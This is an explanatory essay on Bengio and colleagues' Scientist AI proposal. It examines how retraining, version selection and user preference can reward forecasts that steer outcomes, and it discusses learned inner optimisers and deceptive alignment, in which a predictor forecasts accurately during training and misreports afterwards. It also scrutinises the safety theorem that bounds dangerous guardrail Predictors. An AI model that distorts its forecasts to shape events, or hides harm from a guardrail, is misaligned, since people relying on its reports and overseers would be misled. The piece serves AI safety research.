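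Using the Predictor to monitor an existing AI agent of equal capability would roughly double the computing bill, since developers would have to train both models. Bengio agreed with this estimate but thinks a guardrail could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. A Scientist AI that also acted as an agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which he says is more than LawZero can afford.

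At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments, before Canada and Germany made their much larger commitment. Bengio thought hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept. He hopes a successful one would persuade companies to pay for larger systems, including ones trained from scratch.

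## Can a reward for influence return through retraining and model selection?

A predictor trained once on fixed records soon goes out of date, so its developers will train new versions and choose which to release. By then, people will have acted on the old version's answers. Even if no single training run rewards influence, the sequence of runs may favour models whose answers changed events. This could happen if developers retrain on data that earlier forecasts shaped, pick between saved models by their results after release, keep the versions that users prefer, or let the system decide which data to gather next.

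### Retraining on data that earlier forecasts shaped

On the crowdfunding website, a published forecast of *p* gives a campaign a 0.2 + 0.6*p* chance of success. Suppose a model publishes 0.9 for every campaign. About 74% of them succeed, so a model retrained on the results publishes 0.74. Then 64.4% succeed, and the next model publishes 0.644. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5, and after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.502.

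Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this process and distinguish two properties that a model may have:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that this model's release produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the other model's own release would produce.

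On the website, the stable forecast is 0.5, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25. The optimal forecasts are 0 and 1, with a loss of 0.20. Retraining leads to the forecast that scores worst after release because each run treats the latest results as fixed labels.

Stable and optimal forecasts are usually closer together than this. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a 60% chance if the published forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to that chance. The stable forecast is about 64%, which is correct once published. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the true chance is then only 67.5%. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the distance between stable and optimal models cannot exceed a limit proportional to the strength of the influence. For the crowdfunding website, the limit is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5.

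Their main theorem says that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss, and *β* limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. For the Brier score and a model whose only parameter is its forecast, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the influence *ε* must be below 1. On the website it is 0.6, which is also the factor by which the error shrinks each round. If this condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if an event happens exactly when its forecast is below one half, the retrained models' forecasts alternate between 1 and 0.

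Large neural networks don't meet this condition, because their loss doesn't curve upwards everywhere in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits networks better, since very different parameters can produce the same predictions.

Retraining can also aim to predict what would have happened without the model's release. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a setting in which developers re-estimate this using data collected after a release. Retraining then keeps returning the same predictor, even though that predictor doesn't have the lowest loss after release.

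### When the influence is strong

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model affects the data more than anything else does. In one example, a video platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time. If the actual watch time is 10 minutes plus 1.5 times the prediction, retraining raises a prediction of 10 minutes to 25, then to 47.5, and the predictions keep growing. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on high predictions stops this growth. For example, a penalty that halves what each retraining would otherwise predict makes the predictions settle at 20 minutes.

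The prediction is still wrong, since people then watch for 40 minutes. But the ranking is still correct, because a video with twice the intrinsic appeal would get a prediction of 40. A correct ranking may be enough for a platform that only has to order its videos, but a guardrail needs an accurate probability.

Another of Hardt's results is more useful for a predictor of probabilities. If the response to forecasts is linear and doesn't change, it can be calculated from two rounds of retraining. On the website, the forecast fell by 0.16 in the first round, from 0.9 to 0.74, and by 0.096 in the second. The ratio of the second fall to the first, 0.6, is the strength of the influence. Subtracting 0.6 × 0.9 from 0.74 leaves the 0.2 that doesn't depend on the forecast, and 0.2/(1 − 0.6) gives the stable forecast of 0.5 without further rounds. The method fails if backers change how they respond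 to forecasts between rounds.

Language models face a similar loop when they train on text that earlier models wrote. In Hardt's idealised analysis, with unlimited data and perfect training, even a small share of fresh human text pulls the model back toward the human distribution. If 90% of each new training set comes from the previous model and 10% from people, the model's distance from that distribution falls to 35% of its starting value in ten rounds. If developers also keep all the old data, convergence is very slow, and each halving of the distance eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about a thousand.

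Experimental results are less uniform. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports that the damage to quality and diversity was larger when the human data had a more varied vocabulary, and smaller when those data were of higher quality or more varied in meaning. Political bias could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the political leaning of the human text. These changes can make a predictor worse, but they are drift rather than a reward for influence, since nothing in the loop favours a model for the effects of its text.

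Retraining can still preserve influence that it doesn't reward. In the random-walk example, the forecasts that hold the marker near +10 all come true, so a model retrained on the records would publish the same forecasts and keep the marker there. Developers could expose the steering by varying the published probabilities, because the records would then include other forecasts that also came true.

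### Choosing between versions by their results after release

A training run usually produces many saved versions of a model, and developers have to pick one. Suppose three versions of the crowdfunding model publish probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0. All three come from training that treats outcomes as fixed labels, and they differ only because training is noisy. The developers release each version to a share of the website's visitors and keep the one with the best Brier score. If each campaign's backers see only one version, the version that publishes 0 has the lowest expected loss, so the developers keep it.

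They don't need much data to make this mistake. About 250 campaigns are enough to show a difference between forecasts of 0 and 0.5 that is twice its standard error, though separating 0.4 from 0.5 would take about 10,000. Ordinary training between releases would also pull the forecasts back towards 0.5, so the outcome depends on whether training or selection has the stronger effect.

Krueger and colleagues tested this contest between training and selection. Besides the prediction task in which their learners passed until the experimenters added population-based training, they built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

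| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The experimenters trained them to maximise only the current reward, so the learners should defect. Cooperation is the fault here because it shows that a learner is giving up current reward to change its future situation.

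Learners trained without population-based training almost always defected. Adding it as an outer loop of selection often produced learners that cooperated, even though the rewards and the learners' own training rule stayed the same. Cooperation was most common with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner, and with frequent comparisons, which let the unusual learner spread.

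Krueger and colleagues expected the outer loop to reveal the incentive by comparing rewards over a longer period. But cooperation also appeared when the loop compared learners after every step. Their explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and has therefore just received a higher reward. The comparison attributes that reward to the learner's current parameters, although its earlier move produced it.

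To check this, the experimenters ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, without any outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when given a particular starting memory and state. Longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same failure. A method that optimizes only immediate reward can therefore still pick up a long-term incentive through a correlation in its data.

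### Swapping contexts between learners

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several learners train in separate copies of the same environment and move to a different copy at each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Selection then no longer favours this behaviour, because it makes competing learners look better.

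In both simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiment, swapping eliminated the runs in which the learner mostly cooperated.

It failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click. The article the network ranked first increased that user type's interest in its topic. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked that article. A recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by learning what users wanted or by making its audience easier to predict.

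Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 in a population that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Selection produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and users' interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders that had gone through selection caused more change than equally accurate ones that hadn't. Below 60%, they caused less, which suggests that only fairly capable learners can exploit the incentive to influence the audience.

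Context swapping had no clear effect on these changes when combined with selection, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the audiences diverge, so a recommender that suits one audience doesn't suit the next. A company that rotated its models between countries would probably have the same problem. The simulation is crude, and its designers built the audience's responses into it, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform. But it shows that even selecting for accuracy can increase a recommender's influence on its users.

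### Keeping the versions that users prefer

Users' preferences can shape a model even if they never enter its training. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had a training reward based on users' ratings, but a company could also use such ratings to choose between finished models. Suppose training produces 20 versions of a weather predictor. Their forecasts of the chance of rain are right on average but vary between versions, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Users planning outdoor parties prefer the versions that make rain sound less likely. If the company keeps the most popular version, it will understate the chance of rain by about 1.9 points on average.

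If each new version starts from the parameters of the last winner and varies by the same amount, the error could reach almost 19 points after ten releases. If the company instead trains every version from scratch on the same records, the error stays near 1.9 points, because the next 20 versions again vary around the right answer. Training from scratch protects against this accumulation, but developers may still carry over training settings and data-preparation software that they chose because an earlier version was popular.

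Selecting among a few independent runs is also unlikely to turn up something rare. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, then choosing among 20 runs raises the chance to at most 20 in a million, whatever the selection criterion. Mild flattery is a more realistic concern because it is common enough for users to find it among a handful of versions.

### Letting the system choose its data

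A predictor could also help decide which measurements people make next. Suppose a laboratory can test one more reservoir for lead. The predictor gives lead a probability of 0.5 in one reservoir and 0.02 in another. A perfect test of the first would provide one bit of information on average, and a perfect test of the second about 0.14 bits. A system that maximizes expected information would choose the first.

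A system that developers reward for low error on the new measurement would choose the second, because its expected Brier loss there is about 0.02 instead of 0.25. It would look more accurate while learning almost nothing. The fault is the same as steering a campaign towards a predictable result, except that the system picks a measurement that is easy to predict instead of influencing the outcome.

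Rewarding information avoids that problem but can encourage intrusive experiments. The quickest way to learn how backers respond to forecasts is to publish 0 for some campaigns and 1 for others, which would harm the people who run them. The guardrail would have to treat each proposed experiment as an action with its own risk of harm. Some experiments also change what they measure. Perdomo and colleagues mention that predictions of where crime will occur affect where police go, which may deter crime there.

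Bengio and colleagues address part of this problem by using a fixed dataset for each training run, so the run cannot reward a Predictor for manipulating the collection of future data. They also require that nobody choose the data to make the resulting posterior cause a particular effect. They think choosing data this way would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they leave such attacks outside their analysis. The question would be harder to set aside for a system that proposed its own experiments over many runs, especially if developers judged it by how well its later versions performed.

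### What the Scientist AI rules cover between runs

Bengio and colleagues allow the results of a release to enter training only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a new run. One record might state that the website published 0.9 for a campaign, and another that the campaign failed. The new Predictor uses these records as evidence about how backers respond. No update rewards or penalises the old Predictor for the failure.

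Within a run, developers may choose between checkpoints only by measures computed from the fixed dataset. This excludes the live test that favoured a forecast of 0. The fixed data can include outcomes that an earlier model influenced, provided that developers account for what that model published. Suppose that the old model always published 0, so that 20% of campaigns succeeded. If developers ignore what the website published and compare forecasts with the outcomes, 0 has a Brier loss of 0.20 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The old model then scores better because of its own influence, even though the records were fixed before the comparison. If developers instead ask for the chance of success given that the website published 0, the best answer is 0.2, with a loss of 0.16. Developers can ask this of a Scientist AI because its design treats published forecasts as interventions.

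The rules are less clear about choices between training runs. The introduction to the formal paper says that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future Predictors, but the ban on consequence-based training signals in Requirement 3.36 covers only a single training process. Another requirement is that the code around the Predictor must choose by explicit, audited criteria, such as calibration on the fixed data or a static set of tests. A company could apply the same standard when choosing which finished Predictor to release, but the paper doesn't say so explicitly.

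No developer can impose such a rule on customers. Suppose two forecasting companies each serve their own campaigns and publish their track records. One publishes 0.5, while the other publishes 0 and gets a better average Brier score. A careful customer comparing the records would choose the second company, whose forecasts are less honest and harm the campaigns. If investors and rival companies then copy its methods, the market acts as an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A contest that scored only unread forecasts would remove this advantage, but it would also stop measuring what customers pay for, which is how accurate a forecast remains after they have seen it.

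Developers should withdraw a released Predictor if it contributes to a serious accident, but doing so selects against a model because of what its answers caused. A single withdrawal exerts little selection pressure, but the risk grows if developers keep replacing versions until the accidents stop. The surviving version may predict harm better, or its answers may make harm harder to notice. To tell which, developers would have to test that version on fixed records of accidents that neither it nor earlier versions could have influenced or concealed.

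## Does an objective without a reward for influence yield a network without goals?

Removing every reward for influence controls what training favours, but it does not determine what the trained network computes. Suppose two networks forecast crowdfunding campaigns equally well on stored records. The first reports its estimate of each campaign's chance of success. The second searches for the report that will give it the lowest loss in the long run. On stored records they give identical answers and have the same loss, because no report can change an outcome already recorded. On the live website, where backers respond to forecasts, the second network publishes 0 or 1 for a campaign where the first publishes 0.5, provided it has learned how backers respond.

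### Learned inner optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person looked for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system does this depends on its internal workings, so its behaviour alone can't establish it.

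Training is an optimiser, since it searches for parameters that give a low loss. If it produces a network that also runs a search, the network is a mesa-optimiser, and the standard it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective. It only has to produce good scores in training, and it may later diverge from the training objective. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and the difference shows only in a maze with blue doors.

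In the most dangerous case, called deceptive alignment, a network whose objective differs from the training objective understands its training well enough to behave as the developers want until training can no longer change it. Such a predictor would forecast accurately throughout training and misreport afterwards.

Training might produce a search that no developer asked for because a search is a compact way to handle varied tasks. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. A task comes in *N* varieties, each needing its own strategy, and training has *P* bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the remaining options. Training can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search that contributes *x* bits to any variety it meets. It has to spread the rest over all the varieties, so each one receives

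(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

For example, let *P* be 10,000 and let a search of strength *x* cost *x*² bits:

| Varieties of task | Best strength for the search | Bits per variety with the search | Bits per variety without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Search contributes little with ten varieties and everything with 200. The paper admits that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but the general point is plausible. A preference for short programs also favors search, since instructions for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze.

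Scientist AI's task has several features that the 2019 paper associates with inner optimisers. The model must answer questions on any subject, so the task is extremely varied. The model's prior favours short descriptions. Most of its data records what people said, so it must model people, and a network that can reason about people's plans may be able to reuse the same machinery to plan.

The Predictor keeps no record of the questions it has answered. Bengio and colleagues count this as a mitigation, because memory that lasts from one use to the next favours inner optimisers by giving them time for longer computations. The mitigation is only partial, since the surrounding code may include a history of earlier releases in the context when it queries the Predictor about harm.

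### Predicting agents

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list what a pretrained language model might be internally. The candidates include a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy (the schemer above), and a deceptive agent seeking power. They hope for the predictive model and require it to be myopic, meaning that it makes each answer the best prediction available and never alters an early answer to make later ones easier. They think prediction is the easiest objective they know of to instil correctly, because it is so simple. They also consider pretraining relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and would inspect the network's internals for further reassurance.

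The 2023 paper focuses mostly on the risks that remain if training succeeds. A pure predictor asked to continue a document gives what the document's most likely author would write. Suppose a user asks for a paper that solves a research problem far beyond anyone alive today. A good predictor might infer that something very strange had happened, such as a malign superintelligence writing the paper to deceive its readers, and would then write what that system would write. The text would reflect the predicted agent's goals even though the predictor has none of its own. The paper therefore advises developers to ask for predictions of human authors, and calls it highly unsafe to ask a model to predict itself or another AI.

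The same problem affects written reasoning. If a language model is a predictor, its chain of thought is a prediction of how some reasoner would think, and readers need to know which reasoner before they can trust it.

Scientist AI is less exposed because it returns probabilities of statements instead of an author's words. If the records contain evidence that some AI system is planning sabotage, an honest Predictor gives sabotage a high probability, and the guardrail becomes stricter. Bengio and colleagues point out that the Bayesian posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. But they say that a program could recover next-word probabilities from the Predictor, and sampling text that way would bring back the 2023 problem.

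Training could still produce a network that gives sensible explanations and accurate answers almost everywhere, yet underestimates harm when it matters. The paper's safety theorem is about how likely this is.

### The three premises of the safety theorem

The theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor, whatever makes it dangerous. It doesn't prove that the Predictor has no inner optimiser.

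Developers choose a harmful event and a limit on how far the Predictor's released answers may raise the log-odds of that event, compared with releasing nothing. Suppose the limit is 0.69, which means doubling the odds, and the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if nothing is released. A Predictor then counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, raises the probability above about 2 in 10,000. Both figures are posterior probabilities, so a hazard with no evidence in the data does not count.

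The argument first assumes that causing the harm takes coordination. The guardrail blocks answers that look risky, so a Predictor that helps cause a disaster must underestimate the risk many times or by a very large amount, and its errors must be coordinated. Bengio and colleagues treat this as the statistical signature of intention, meaning that the system reliably reaches an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. The assumption fits a slow takeover of a company's computer systems better than a single wrong answer about a toxin. The paper excludes harm from unintended, uncoordinated mistakes.

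The next premise is that dangerous Predictors are rare among Predictors with the same loss. Rarity among random networks would not be enough, because networks that can forecast the weather are also extremely rare among random networks, and training still produces them because they have a low loss. The paper therefore groups all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss and defines R_shell as the largest fraction of any band that is dangerous. The fractions are weighted by the initialisation distribution, which is the distribution of networks before training.

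The remaining premise is that training doesn't concentrate on the dangerous part of a band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band. If training selected networks within each band exactly as initialisation does, C_bad would be 1. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward networks for the effects of their released answers, so nothing directly steers the search towards danger. C_bad would be high only if danger happened to correlate with something the training algorithm does respond to, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss.

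### The bound and its proof

Under these premises, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For the proof, let *w* be the probability that the trained Predictor falls in a given band, *d* the dangerous fraction of that band after training, and *r* the dangerous fraction at initialisation.

1. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum of *w* × *d* over all the bands.
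2. By the definition of C_bad, *d* is at most C_bad × *r*.
3. By the definition of R_shell, *r* is at most R_shell.
4. The sum is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell times the sum of the *w*'s, which is 1.

Suppose, for example, that C_bad is 100:

| Loss band | Probability of landing there | Dangerous fraction at initialisation | Largest dangerous fraction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 1 in a billion | 100 in a billion |
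| Middle | 0.6 | 4 in a billion | 400 in a billion |
| Low | 0.3 | 2 in a billion | 200 in a billion |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives at most 310 in a billion. The theorem's bound is 100 times the worst initial fraction, or 400 in a billion.

The algebra is sound, and Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one accepts the premise about training. That premise requires only that C_bad be finite. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on how small the two factors are, and neither can be computed directly in practice.

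The theorem also requires the guardrail to work when the Predictor is perfect, so the paper separately assumes that the exact posterior, behind its guardrail, stays within the overall limit. A rule that checks one answer at a time may not be enough to ensure this. If each of 1,000 releases raised the odds of a disaster by 1%, and the increases multiplied, the odds would rise by a factor of about 21,000.

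The paper's appendix gives a weaker result that does not depend on the premise about training. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's. The result does not cover networks that fall short of the posterior, as every real network will.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

The paper illustrates rarity with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to many initially healthy users would probably take a long period of gradual influence, and the guardrail would have to misjudge one reply after another. Take 100 users with 100 safety-critical turns each. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is

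0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however those errors arise. This warning matters because a neural network computes all its answers with the same parameters. If a Predictor had learned to call a reply harmful only when the reply is alarming on its own, that one misunderstanding would make it pass every step of a gradual manipulation, for every user.

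| How the errors arise | Fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently, each in 1% of Predictors | 10^−20,000 |
| From one misunderstanding that 1 in 1,000 Predictors share | at least 0.001 |
| Always together, in the same 1% of Predictors | 0.01 |

In all three rows, a tester who looked at a single turn could find the same error rate of about 1%. The number of turns makes the harm look impossible in the top row but has no effect in the other two.

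The paper gives several answers to this. A misunderstanding that serves the harmful event already counts towards R_shell, so the theorem covers it. Large and widespread errors would raise the loss and move the Predictor to another band. A distorted idea of harm should also be inconsistent with paraphrases, entailments and contradictions elsewhere in the data, which the objective penalises. An inner optimiser's aims would have to show up in the statements the Explainer proposes, or it would have to maintain a coherent pattern of errors, which the paper argues is rare.

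These answers work better against a liar than against an honest misunderstanding. Someone who lies about a few topics has to keep the lies consistent with everything else, which is hard. The misunderstanding about alarming replies is already consistent, and paraphrasing a question would not expose it. It might also add very little to the training loss. If the posterior gives a 5% risk and the Predictor reports 0.1%, the expected log loss on that question rises by about 0.15. If such questions carry a thousandth of the training weight, the total loss rises by about 0.00015, and many harmless networks will have at least that much extra loss for other reasons. Giving safety questions more weight would help, and the paper requires that their weight not be negligible.

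A technical appendix makes the argument from rarity more precise. It models the Predictors in a band as points on a sphere with *d* dimensions, roughly one for each question, and assumes that the harm depends on *m* of the questions. On average, a fraction *m*/*d* of a Predictor's squared error falls on those *m* questions. If *d* is 10,000 and *m* is 100, the average is 1%, and by the appendix's formula, at most about 10^−90 of the Predictors have 5% or more of their squared error on those questions.

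This depends on errors spreading evenly in every direction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some directions may be flat, meaning the network can move a long way along them with little change in its loss. If the harmful errors lie along such directions, the average share could itself be 5%, and then the formula would give no protection. Shared parameters make this a serious possibility, since errors on thousands of similar questions may amount to movement in a single direction. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how many independent directions a real network has, which makes the premise about rarity the weakest part of the argument.

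### Searching for dangerous Predictors

Developers could test the theorem's premises by training many Predictors from independent random starting points, sorting them into narrow loss bands, and attacking them with adversarial questions, concentrating on the bands where training usually ends. If many turned out to be dangerous, a claim that R_shell is tiny would be doubtful. The cause might instead be a large C_bad, but the Predictors would lack the promised safety either way.

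Passing the test would show much less. If 300 independent runs produced no dangerous Predictor, developers could be 95% confident only that the rate of dangerous Predictors was below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without one. Bengio and colleagues accept that such searches can refute the claim that R_shell is small but cannot certify it.

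R_shell is also hard to sample, because it describes networks drawn from the initialisation distribution that have a low loss, and a random network almost never does. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level. It also suggests stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of training with added noise that keeps moving between networks instead of converging on one.

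Developers could also check C_bad by testing whether gradients, curvature or the state of the training algorithm predict which networks within one loss band are dangerous. If they predict this well, training has information that could unintentionally influence whether it produces a dangerous network. Since dangerous networks should be scarce, researchers would have to use a stand-in, such as networks that make a particular kind of error about harm.

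All of these tests need a standard for what counts as dangerous, and the paper's standard is a posterior that nobody can calculate for the real world. It seems sensible to start with small artificial worlds whose posteriors are known, although shared misunderstandings may be rarer in networks trained on those worlds than in a network that has learned all of human language.

### A classifier of chess moves

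Some critics think this argument draws too sharp a distinction between predictors and agents. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues call a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, unlike a classifier trained only to fit observations. But a developer could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If a program then plays the top-rated move each time, the classifier has become a chess player, although the network is the same and only the interpretation of its outputs has changed. The critics add that any language model can be described as merely predicting the next token, so a harmless description is little evidence that a model is safe.

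The usual reply is that the agency is in the surrounding code. Suppose the network estimates the probability that White wins after each possible move. The same network can then be used to play either side, depending on whether a program picks the move with the highest probability or the lowest. The preference for one side is in a line of code that anyone can read and change. Bengio and colleagues similarly concede that a complete system may be agentic even if its Predictor is not.

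This explains well where the goal is, but it is less useful for judging whether the whole system is safe, because the network supplies nearly all the skill and the dangerous line of code is easy to write. The theorem covers only the Predictor's own misalignment, and the paper leaves the safety of agents built around it to future work.

The reply also depends on how the network learned to produce its ratings. If it learned from a fixed collection of games, its ratings only describe those games. If developers trained it by trial and error to win its own games, its outputs were selected for their effects, even if they are called classifications. The critics' example therefore shows that the label given to the outputs doesn't matter, but not that training is irrelevant.

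Other sceptics accept that training matters, but place objectives on a spectrum by how strongly they encourage agency. A system rewarded for a company's share price over several years of trading is at one end, and would almost certainly become an agent if it became competent at all. A network scored only on its answers is at the other end. These sceptics suggest that because agency is useful, a non-agentic predictor might need much more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power might bring some agency back. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect on agency.

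Bengio and colleagues partly address this by having the surrounding code search databases and run simulations for the Predictor. A learned component may choose which tool to use, but its choices should count as successful only if they improve the fit to the posterior. If the Predictor itself were trained on the results of its own actions, the theorem would no longer apply to it.

### Predicting and acting in trained models

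Experiments on language models offer some evidence of a trade-off between predicting and acting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two families of open models, Llama 2 and OLMo, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models were worse after this training at predicting every kind of text tested, including web pages, scientific papers and chat transcripts like those they were meant to produce. Further training on the test material didn't close the gap.

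The trained models were better at predicting their own output. While writing, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the original models. In 100 responses to the same question, whole sentences recurred word for word and in the same order. Li and colleagues suggest that the models follow an implicit plan. They also suggest that any agent has to make its own future predictable to carry out a plan, whereas a predictor of other people's text has to preserve the real uncertainty in that text. They conclude that a general system might do better with separate models for acting and predicting, which is roughly the division that Scientist AI proposes.

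The models in that study are now old, and although the results show that training a predictor to act can damage its predictions, they don't show that a network trained only to predict stays free of goals. The damage may also come from the particular training method, since rewarding a few approved styles of answer would narrow the range of a model's answers even if it didn't make the model more of an agent.

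More recent work treats prediction and planning as separable. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines a world model by how well it simulates the effects of actions over time and leaves planning out of the definition, so a weather emulator or a video generator can be an advanced world model without a planner. The survey also notes that acting well takes exploration, a specified reward and search, as well as accurate prediction. These points are conceptual, and modeling scheming is far less useful for predicting weather than for predicting human language.

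*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) measures prediction and action separately at 710 decision points from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For prediction, it takes the log-probability a model assigns to what actually happens next and subtracts the log-probability the model assigns to a mismatched observation. Values of −12 and −20, for example, give a score of 8. For action, it samples 64 responses at each point to see which actions the model chooses. These measurements can show whether better prediction leads to different behaviour, but the models already have a task to carry out, so the results can't show whether goals arise in a network trained only to predict.

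The crowdfunding website would allow a more direct test, because the right answers are known. Scientist AI's surrounding code looks for a forecast that will stay correct after release, according to the Predictor. A Predictor with the goal of making outcomes easy to predict would therefore have to estimate that a campaign has no chance of success once a forecast of 0 is published, when its true chance is 20%. Researchers could train many small networks on simulated crowdfunding records and check whether their errors lean towards 0 and 1 more than ordinary inaccuracy would explain.
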